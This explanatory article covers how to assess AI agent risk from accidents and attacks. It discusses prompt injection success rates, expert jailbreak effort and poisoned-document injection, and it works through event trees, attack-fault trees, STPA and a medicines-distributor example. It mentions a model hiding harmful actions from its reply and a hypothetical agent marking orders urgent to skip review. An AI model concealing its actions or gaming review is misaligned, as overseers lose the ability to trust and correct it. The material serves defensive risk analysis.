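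An attack success rate depends as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the same model operated a screen, attackers succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 web browser scenarios. A rate of zero may mean that the model is strong or that the test has become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models have "saturated" the commonly used robustness tests, so OpenAI trained an AI system to look for new attacks.

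Some figures have no clear unit. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for a newer model, which resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of those hidden in outside content. If the remaining 2.87% is a rate per attempt, the formula gives an attacker with 15 independent attempts a 35% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds after many attempts, the model is about as robust as the best in the table. In a comparison of documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published results for repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score based on known attacks, and Google published no prompt injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

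The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also measures how much effort an expert needs to jailbreak a model. Its staff look for a universal jailbreak, which works on many harmful requests and so could be used throughout a long and dangerous project. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies of AISI reports that his team has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. For some models, the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also gives this roughly 40-fold increase, but only for certain kinds of request. Davies puts the effort at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. These figures date from December 2025 and predate all the models in the table.

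If a study reports the hours of effort an attack took, and not only its success rate, an assessor can estimate the attack's cost and compare it with the attacker's expected gain. At €100 an hour, seven hours of expert work cost €700, enough to deter a curious teenager but not a fraudster who expects €30,000. But the attacker pays this cost only once. If he shares the jailbreak, the next user needs only minutes to use it, until the developer notices and blocks it.

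### What the tests leave out

Testers decide how many attacks to make, so the analyst still has to estimate separately how many a real system will face. If 0.2% of doctored invoices succeed, a company that receives five a year should expect one success in a century, while a company that receives 5,000 should expect ten a year. Dziemian and colleagues likewise point out that even a low rate is a real risk for agents that read thousands of outside documents a day.

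The tests also don't measure what a success is worth to the attacker. Participants in a competition earn prizes for breaking any scenario, so they distribute their effort differently than real criminals would. A thief might spend months on a single system that controls large payments.

The rates also don't measure the harm that follows. Dziemian and colleagues' competition counted one success whether an agent marked an important email as read or put a hidden weakness into a company's software. Real companies may have further safeguards that a test of the model leaves out, such as the wholesaler's phone call to the supplier.

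The definition of success can make the measured rate too low for a particular use. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply. Claude Opus 4.5 met the full standard in 0.5% of attempts. But it concealed only about a quarter of the harmful actions it took, which implies that it took a harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The 2% figure is the better one for the wholesaler if its assistant pays invoices without waiting for anyone to read its reply.

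### Too low or too high?

Security researchers often treat a measured success rate as a lower limit on vulnerability, because testers run out of time and ideas, while attackers can keep searching after the test ends and need only one method that the testers missed. Nasr and colleagues argue that only a successful attack is conclusive, since a failed one shows just that this attempt did not break the defence. Defences that were later broken after tests had measured attack success rates near zero strongly support this view.

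Dziemian and colleagues, in contrast, call their rates an upper bound. Their participants saw the whole conversation into which they were inserting an attack and knew which action to trigger. A real fraudster does not know what the wholesaler's bookkeeper has typed or which tools the assistant has. He would have to find out first, and he might be detected while doing so.

How much such knowledge helps an attacker varies. Against one of the 12 defences, Nasr and colleagues' automated attack succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Secrecy would have stopped about a fifth of the attacks that succeeded with full knowledge, which is useful but far from enough. But the experiment tested only the effect of knowing the defence, and an outsider may also lack other things, such as a copy of the system to practise on.

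Calling the competition's published success rates an upper bound is also too strong, because they are averages that include beginners' attempts. A small number of skilled participants accounted for a disproportionate share of the results. A skilled attacker's success rate is therefore probably higher than the published one. Attackers also had only one turn in each conversation, so the rates do not cover attackers who can respond to what the agent does.

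The two views are easier to reconcile once the analyst specifies which attacker's success she wants to predict. A competition rate is probably too high for the average fraudster, who sends a standard invoice to thousands of companies. It is almost certainly too low for the best attacker the company might face, and the results against adaptive attackers are a better guide in that case.

Some security experts would not rely on either number. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, calls the safeguards on hosted models "modestly effective" and describes the best current practice as assuming that a model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. In an event tree, this amounts to setting the attack success rate to 100%. This is a sound rule for deciding what an assistant may access. But an analyst who always assumes 100% cannot tell whether a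 more robust model is worth its price or whether another check is worth adding.

She can instead work out how high the rate would have to be to change the decision. Suppose 20 doctored invoices a year reach the wholesaler's assistant, the company's other checks miss one wrong payment in 50, and each loss is €30,000. If *p* is the attack success rate, the expected annual loss is 20 × *p* × 0.02 × €30,000, or €12,000 × *p*. That is €24 at the 0.2% measured for Opus 5 and about €11,500 at the 96% of an adaptive attack. If phoning suppliers costs €3,000 a year and prevents all of these losses, it pays for itself once *p* is above 25%. Published rates are far below that for ordinary attempts on the best models and far above it for adaptive attackers. The manager therefore needs to judge whether more than about a quarter of those invoices will come from people who have worked out how to fool this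 particular assistant, rather than find a more precise benchmark.

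## How can both sources go into one assessment?

The wholesaler could consider only attacks when deciding whether to phone its suppliers. But a company deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to use has to measure accidents and attacks on the same scale. It also has to find out where they share a cause, because one safeguard may then reduce both.

Suppose a medicines distributor uses an AI agent to read hospital orders, match them to products in stock and release the shipments. The company has tested the agent on its standard order form. Staff sometimes give it other work, such as scanned letters asking for imported drugs, and outsiders can email it. The worst outcome would be a shipment of the wrong drug that kills many patients.

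### Listing hazards by aspect

Wisakanto and colleagues designed their framework, PRA for AI, for assessments that cover both sources. The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, the nonprofit project where they work, offers it as a spreadsheet workbook. The project's web page, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, gives both a jailbreak by a hostile actor and a mistake by the model as examples of initiating events, so accidents and attacks go through the same steps.

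Assessors first choose one of 11 levels of thoroughness and a time frame, such as one year. They then look for hazards by going through the system's "aspects", which fall into four categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, and domain knowledge is the information it has about particular subjects. Affordances are the inputs, tools and surroundings it works with, and impact domains are the people, institutions and natural systems it can affect. At the distributor, matching orders to products is a capability, and drug names and doses are domain knowledge. The inbox and the permission to release shipments are affordances, and patients' health is an impact domain.

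For each aspect, assessors imagine that it reaches the highest level plausible for this system while everything else stays the same. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis. The distributor's assessors might imagine that a hurried administrator gives the agent every permission in the stock system. The agent would be no more capable, but it could release drugs that the company has quarantined. In more thorough versions, assessors also look at pairs of aspects. Knowing which drugs can replace each other is fairly harmless in an agent that only answers questions, but more dangerous in one that can also ship drugs.

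Assessors then make a competence and incompetence pass, in which they ask how the system could do harm by succeeding or by failing. The agent might fail by confusing two drugs with similar names. It might also succeed too well, for example by marking every order as urgent because urgent orders skip review. The workbook gives examples of both kinds at each level of severity, so that assessors don't list only the kind that comes to mind more easily.

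This pass treats accidents and attacks alike. A mix-up between two drugs is an incompetence hazard whether it results from a doctor's handwriting or from an order that a criminal worded to cause it. Assessors distinguish the two when they describe how the hazard leads to harm.

### Tracing the pathways to harm

A pathway in the framework starts with an aspect of the system, passes through a hazard and intermediate steps to a vulnerable point in society, and ends with the people or institutions harmed. Assessors also name the mechanism by which the risk passes from each step to the next.

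Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate this with a poisoned document. An agent can add outside documents to its reference library, so an attacker can plant one that contains hidden instructions. When the agent recalls the document during a later query, it follows the instructions and forwards confidential data to a stranger, and the people described in the data lose their privacy.

The list of mechanisms includes "adversarial exploitation" and "targeted misuse", as well as untargeted misuse by careless users. Others are ways that harm can grow, such as small errors accumulating or many organisations suffering the same error because they use similar models.

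Assessors can trace a pathway forward from the system, as in an event tree, or backward from the harm, as in a fault tree. Someone at the distributor who starts from the harm "patients receive the wrong drug" may think of an altered product catalogue, which she might have missed starting from the agent.

### Likelihood and severity bands

The assessors give each scenario a severity level. The levels cover deaths and financial losses, which are the easiest to compare, and also effects such as unemployment, environmental damage and war.

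| Severity level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion |

The $40 billion at level 4 is probably a misprint for $400 billion, since levels 3 and 5 both equate one death with $10 million. The scale is meant for harm to society. The wholesaler's loss of €30,000 would not reach the lowest level.

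Each likelihood level from 1 to 8 spans a factor of ten. Level 8 covers a chance of 1 in 10 or more within the time frame, and level 1 covers a chance between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. Level 0 is for events with a chance below 1 in a trillion, so no level covers chances between 1 in a trillion and 1 in 100 million.

The table of likelihoods gives everyday examples to help assessors judge small chances, but two of its poker hands are in each other's bands. The chance of being dealt four of a kind is about 1 in 4,200, and the chance of a straight flush is about 1 in 72,000. An assessor who relied on these examples would be off by a factor of ten.

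To choose a likelihood level, assessors divide the scenario into steps and multiply the probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. For misuse, the steps might be that the capability exists, that someone misuses it and that harm follows. Assessors can use test results, such as testers getting past a safety filter 30% of the time, as partial evidence for a step's probability after considering how the test differed from real use. They also have to account for the number of opportunities within the time frame.

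A lookup table then converts the two levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. For example, a "tragic" event with a chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 has risk level 2. If it is one band more likely, it has risk level 3.

### The report card

If several people carry out the assessment, they make their estimates separately, compare their reasons where they disagree strongly, and revise. The team then uses the highest estimate that remains. The report card lists the highest risk level found in each group of aspects and the highest level overall. It comes with a matrix showing the number of scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, and a log of the assessors' reasoning.

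Reporting the highest level prevents mild scenarios from diluting a serious one. It also avoids double counting when a scenario falls into more than one category, since Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately let their categories overlap. For example, the same poisoned order might appear once under the agent's reading ability and again under its inbox. The drawback is that a system with 20 separate scenarios at risk level 2 gets the same overall result as a system with one.

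### Breadth, judgement and testing

Wisakanto and colleagues knowingly give up depth for breadth. By testing the agent on 10,000 orders, the distributor would learn more about drug mix-ups than from this framework, but nothing about an altered catalogue. A company can run such tests and use the results as evidence in the assessment.

The estimates rely heavily on judgement. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to tell small probabilities apart, that the examples in the workbook may narrow assessors' thinking, and that another team might not reproduce the results exactly. They also warn that assessors with the wrong incentives could seriously degrade an assessment.

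The rule of using the highest estimate can distort a comparison between accidents and attacks. Suppose three assessors put the risk from accidents at 2, 3 and 4 in 100,000 a year, and the risk from attacks at 1, 10 and 100. Attacks are about three times as risky as accidents by the middle estimates, but 25 times as risky by the highest. The ratio grows only because the assessors disagree more about attacks than about accidents. According to Touzet and colleagues, analysts in other industries usually aim for the most realistic estimate in probabilistic analyses and keep deliberately pessimistic ones for separate pass-or-fail tests.

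Experts in risk assessment reviewed the framework during its development. They liked that it divides complex scenarios into steps and makes assessors record their uncertainty, and they asked for exercises to train assessors' judgement. When Wisakanto and colleagues published their paper in 2025, the workbook was an early version in "initial user testing". They reported no results from that testing but planned to publish case studies.

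### A worked assessment

The distributor can estimate both sources with the methods from the earlier sections. The numbers here are invented. The agent handles 200,000 tasks a year, and 2% of them are outside its validated range. It makes a harmful error in 1% of the tasks outside that range and in 0.01% of the tasks within it. Human reviewers miss 5% of these errors.

```
Accidents outside the range:  200,000 × 0.02 × 0.01   × 0.05 = 2.00 a year
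Accidents inside the range:   200,000 × 0.98 × 0.0001 × 0.05 = 0.98 a year
```

Attackers run ten campaigns a year against the agent, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. Reviewers miss half of the successful attacks because attackers disguise their work. For simplicity, this example assumes that attempts are independent and that a campaign ends with its first success, even if a reviewer then stops the shipment.

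```
1,000 attempts per campaign:  10 × (1 − 0.999^1000) × 0.5 = 3.16 a year
20 attempts per campaign:     10 × (1 − 0.999^20)   × 0.5 = 0.099 a year
```

If attackers can make 1,000 attempts each, attacks cause a slightly larger number of harmful events than accidents do. If the company blocks each attacker after 20 attempts, attacks cause only about one harmful event in ten years, compared with about 30 from accidents.

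Most harmful events are minor, such as a late delivery. The assessors also want to know the chance of a catastrophe, meaning an event at the "tragic" level (at least 20 deaths). They estimate that the wrong drug is potentially lethal in 1 accident in 100, that 1 in 50 of those shipments goes to many hospitals, and that the hospitals' own pharmacists miss the error in 1 case in 20. Multiplying these estimates gives 1 catastrophe per 100,000 accidents. An attacker who wants to kill people can choose a lethal drug, which removes the factor of 1 in 100, so 1 attack in 1,000 becomes a catastrophe.

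| Source | Harmful events a year | Chance of a catastrophe, in 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents outside the validated range | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| Accidents inside the validated range | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| Attacks, 20 attempts per campaign | 0.10 | 9.9 |
| Total | 3.08 | 12.9 |

Attacks account for about 3% of the harmful events but 77% of the catastrophic risk. In five years, the company's incident log would contain about 15 accidents and most likely no successful attacks, so it would be a poor guide to where the company should spend its money.

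The limit of 20 attempts greatly reduces the catastrophic risk from attacks, which would be 316 in 100,000 a year without it. But the limit works only if attackers cannot get round it by opening new accounts.

Accidents have a 3.0 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and attacks have a 9.9 in 100,000 chance. Both figures fall in the framework's band from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, so both sources have risk level 2, which is the level on the report card. The card doesn't show that attacks are about three times as likely as accidents to cause a catastrophe, or that the combined chance is 12.9 in 100,000 (about 1 in 7,800), which is risk level 3. Assessors can avoid the second problem by adding the probabilities of scenarios that do not overlap before they look up the risk level.

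### One safeguard that reduces both risks

Now suppose half of the successful attacks work only because the agent accepts tasks outside its validated range. For example, attackers might hide instructions in scanned letters, which the company has never tested the agent on. The distributor considers installing software that rejects everything except the standard order form.

This ban reduces the catastrophic risk from 12.9 to 5.9 in 100,000 a year, a reduction of 7.0. Removing the accidents outside the range accounts for 2.0 of this, and stopping half of the successful attacks accounts for the other 5.0. An analyst who looks only at accidents will credit the ban with only the 2.0.

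The difference could change the company's decision. Suppose the company would pay €10,000 a year to reduce the catastrophic risk by 1 in 100,000, and the ban costs €60,000 a year in extra manual work. The quality team studies only accidents and values the ban at €20,000 a year, while the security team studies only attacks and values it at €50,000. Each team would reject the ban, although the two benefits add up to €70,000, which is more than it costs.

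The ban reduces the risk by 7.0 only if the attackers it blocks give up. If they all found another route that worked equally well, the ban would reduce the risk by only 2.0. At a price of €60,000, it is worth buying only if no more than about a fifth of the attackers it blocks find such a route.

Dependence can also arise within the accident estimate. The company's averages, 2% of tasks outside the range and 5% of errors missed, may hide a difference between busy and quiet months. Suppose half of the year's tasks arrive in busy months, when staff give the agent more unusual work and reviewers are tired, so 3% of tasks are outside the range and reviewers miss 8% of errors. In quiet months the figures are 1% and 2%. The averages are the same, but the company has 2.6 accidents a year outside the range instead of 2.0, because more of the errors come when reviewers are least likely to catch them.

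Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks for handling such links. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect each event to the events whose probability it affects. Each event has a table that lists its probability for every combination of the events that point to it. In the distributor's network, arrows would run from "the task is outside the range" to both "the agent makes an error" and "the attack works". The analyst could then change the share of out-of-range tasks once and see the effect on both risks.

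People still have to decide which arrows to include in the network. Touzet and colleagues note that a network's structure is a strong assumption and can be hard to check. If nobody at the distributor suspects that attackers use scanned letters, the second arrow will be missing, and the network's estimate of the ban's benefit will be the same 2.0 as in the accident-only analysis.

### Which conclusions survive a tenfold error?

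The distributor can count its tasks and test the agent, but it has little evidence about how many campaigns to expect, how often an attempt will succeed or how often harm becomes a catastrophe. The table shows how the result changes when one of these three inputs is wrong by a factor of ten. It assumes that attackers are cut off after 20 attempts, and all figures are out of 100,000 a year.

| Changed input | Catastrophic risk from accidents | Catastrophic risk from attacks | Reduction from the ban |
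|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| 1 campaign a year instead of 10 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 100 campaigns a year | 3.0 | 99 | 52 |
| 1% success per attempt instead of 0.1% | 3.0 | 91 | 48 |
| 1 accident in 10,000 becomes a catastrophe | 30 | 9.9 | 25 |
| 1 accident in 1,000,000 becomes a catastrophe | 0.3 | 9.9 | 5.2 |
| 5% of successful attacks need out-of-range tasks | 3.0 | 9.9 | 2.5 |

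The conclusion that attacks are the larger catastrophic risk fails if there is only one campaign a year or if 1 accident in 10,000 becomes a catastrophe. An error of a little more than a factor of three would reverse it.

The attackers' aims are a likely source of such an error. The assessment assumed that all ten would choose a lethal drug, but a thief would rather divert a valuable shipment. If the attackers aim to kill in only one campaign in ten, the catastrophic risk from attacks falls to about 1.1 in 100,000, and accidents are the larger risk. The risk from attacks would be higher than assessed if attackers could choose both the drug and an order that goes to many hospitals. The factor of 1 in 50 would then no longer apply either, and one successful attack in 20 would become a catastrophe.

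The conclusion that limited attacks cause fewer harmful events than accidents is more robust. Ten times as many campaigns would raise the harmful events from limited attacks to 0.99 a year, a third of the 2.98 accidents. Two tenfold errors in the same direction would overturn the conclusion.

The case for limiting attempts is even stronger. The limit reduces successful attacks by a factor of more than five if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and by a factor of almost 50 if the chance is 0.01%. The number of campaigns and the share that become catastrophes don't affect this ratio, because they multiply the risk equally with and without the limit.

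In every row, the ban also reduces the risk by more than an accident-only analysis would show, but the size of the difference varies widely. With one campaign a year, the reduction is 2.5 rather than 2.0, which would probably not change anyone's decision.

The distributor can therefore enforce the limit on attempts without further research. Before it pays for the ban, it should learn more about who attacks similar companies and whether those attackers rely on unusual documents.

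### Attack-fault trees

The worked assessment put accidents and attacks side by side and then added a link between them. An attack-fault tree puts them into one diagram from the start. It is a fault tree in which some of the causes are ordinary failures and others are steps that an attacker takes. The wholesaler's might look like this:

```
A payment goes to the wrong account
└─ BOTH
   ├─ the assistant drafts it, because EITHER
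   │  ├─ it misreads a slip (accident)
   │  └─ it obeys hidden text (attack)
   └─ the register check misses it, because EITHER
      ├─ an outdated account is on the register (accident)
      ├─ a fraudster has registered his account (attack)
      └─ the register is offline and a clerk
         releases the payment anyway (accident)
```

Fault trees help analysts find minimal cut sets, which Touzet and colleagues describe as the smallest combinations of failures that cause the unwanted event. Of the six in this tree, two contain only accidents, one contains only attacks, and three contain both. In one of the mixed sets, a fraudster registers an account under a name like a regular supplier's, and the assistant confuses the two. If one analyst studied accidents and another studied attacks, both might overlook the mixed sets.

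The tree is less useful for calculating a probability. A fraudster chooses whichever combination is easiest for him, so the analyst has to work out the best route for each kind of attacker instead of multiplying average rates. The tree also leaves out time, so she has to calculate the effect of repeated attempts separately.

### Analysing control instead of failure

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from how people and software keep a system within safe limits. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply it to systems that contain AI. They chose it partly because accidents can happen even when every component works as intended, and an analyst who looks only for broken parts may miss such accidents.

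The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw who or what controls each part of the system, by which actions, and what feedback they receive.
3. For each control action, ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Find scenarios that would explain why the unsafe action happens.

In the third step, analysts consider four ways an action can go wrong. At the distributor, for example, a reviewer can put a shipment on hold. She might fail to hold a dangerous shipment, or hold a correct one that a patient urgently needs. She might place the hold after the lorry has left, or the hold might expire too early, so that the agent releases the shipment overnight.

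The event trees in the earlier sections covered only failures to stop something harmful, so they left out the harm a check can do by stopping something good. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues expect timing and duration to be especially difficult with AI, because an agent may act much faster than the person who supervises it. For example, the distributor's agent could release hundreds of shipments while the reviewer reads one order.

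The same unsafe action can result from an agent's mistake or from an attack. The reviewer might approve the wrong drug because the agent misread the order and repeated the mistake in its summary, or because an attacker used hidden text to instruct the agent to write a reassuring summary. In either case, she is more likely to notice the problem if the company shows her the original order beside the summary. Analysts can therefore find a safeguard that helps with both causes without first deciding which is more likely.

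The evidence for using STPA on AI is still limited. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues cite Mylius, who applied it to an AI system and found that it can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. The study by Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues covers a simple arrangement in which people control a process that contains AI. It excludes both systems with several interacting agents and people who deliberately undermine control. They did not compare STPA with other methods, and they say that no method can guarantee a complete list of hazards. Touzet and colleagues describe STPA-Sec, a security version that analysts have increasingly applied to cybersecurity since the mid-2010s.

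STPA does not produce probabilities, so the distributor could not use it to choose between the ban and a second reviewer. The distributor could use STPA to find scenarios and then estimate their likelihood in an event tree.

### Firm prohibitions alongside probabilities

In December 2025, Touzet and colleagues proposed pairing fixed guarantees with probabilities, using two kinds of analysis. In a deterministic analysis, engineers choose a limited set of severe events, assume unfavourable conditions and check whether the system copes. The answer is yes or no, however likely the event is. An airliner, for example, must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. A probabilistic analysis then covers the much larger number of other things that could go wrong.

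The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows why a short list of severe events is not enough. Several equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that deterministic analysis had struggled to predict. Engineers used probabilistic methods more widely afterwards because they could model such combinations.

The US Navy goes furthest in the other direction. Its SUBSAFE programme, which is meant to keep submarines watertight, certifies a vessel only on verifiable evidence, such as measurements and tests, and not on probabilistic assessments, which nobody can verify. Even in this field, analysts have used probabilities for new hazards that lack a track record, such as lithium-ion battery fires.

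For the distributor, a firm prohibition might be that the agent has no permission to release any drug on a list of potentially lethal ones, so a person has to enter those shipments from the original order. Every catastrophe in the worked assessment involved a lethal drug, so this rule would block all of those pathways through the agent, however many campaigns there were and however often an attempt succeeded. The company would still need to estimate how often people make mistakes when they enter such orders by hand, and how likely the remaining, less serious events are.

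How much a ban reduces risk depends on how well it is enforced. Suppose the distributor uses another AI model to decide which documents are outside the validated range. The model rejects 95% of the unusual documents that staff upload by mistake, but only half of those that attackers have disguised. The ban would then reduce the catastrophic risk by 4.4 in 100,000 a year instead of 7.0. Ordinary software that accepts only the fields of the standard order form would be harder to fool, but it would also reject some legitimate orders.

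Since developers cannot yet give strong guarantees about the models themselves, Touzet and colleagues want more research on provably safe AI. In the meantime, they suggest regulators could require developers to model their risks, have independent experts audit the results, and compare those results with a preset limit. They leave the limit to policymakers, since it depends on how much risk a society will accept.

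Such a limit would have to apply to the total risk. If a regulator allowed a catastrophic risk of 10 in 100,000 a year, the distributor's risk from accidents (3.0) and its risk from attacks (9.9) would each fall within the limit, but the agent's total risk of 12.9 would exceed it.

### What developers publish

Touzet and colleagues reviewed developers' practice up to December 2025 and found that published risk estimates were mostly limited to measurements of what models can do. Published scenarios usually covered one area, such as cyber attacks or biological weapons, and did not follow the whole chain from hazard to harm. Developers and researchers also tended to write scenarios and estimate probabilities in separate projects. A combined estimate requires both scenarios and probabilities, because the scenarios show which probabilities to multiply and which to add.

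Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to use safety cases, but Touzet and colleagues argue that these cannot replace a risk model. Someone writing a safety case gathers enough evidence to support the claim that a system is safe, while a risk modeller tries to list the ways it could do harm. A persuasive safety case may therefore leave many of these ways unexamined. Developers can combine the two by using the results of a risk model as evidence in the safety case.

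The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now calls on the companies that sign it to model systemic risks, meaning society-wide risks.

The prompt injection rates that developers published in 2026 give the distributor only one factor in its calculation, the chance that an attack succeeds within a given number of attempts. The distributor can measure its own share of unusual tasks and its reviewers' miss rate. But it sees only the attacks on its own agent, and if attackers' attempts are limited, ten years might pass before an attack does harm. A developer that serves thousands of companies can see far more campaigns, including how many attempts attackers make and whether they return under new accounts. The distributor could ask for those figures before it signs a contract.
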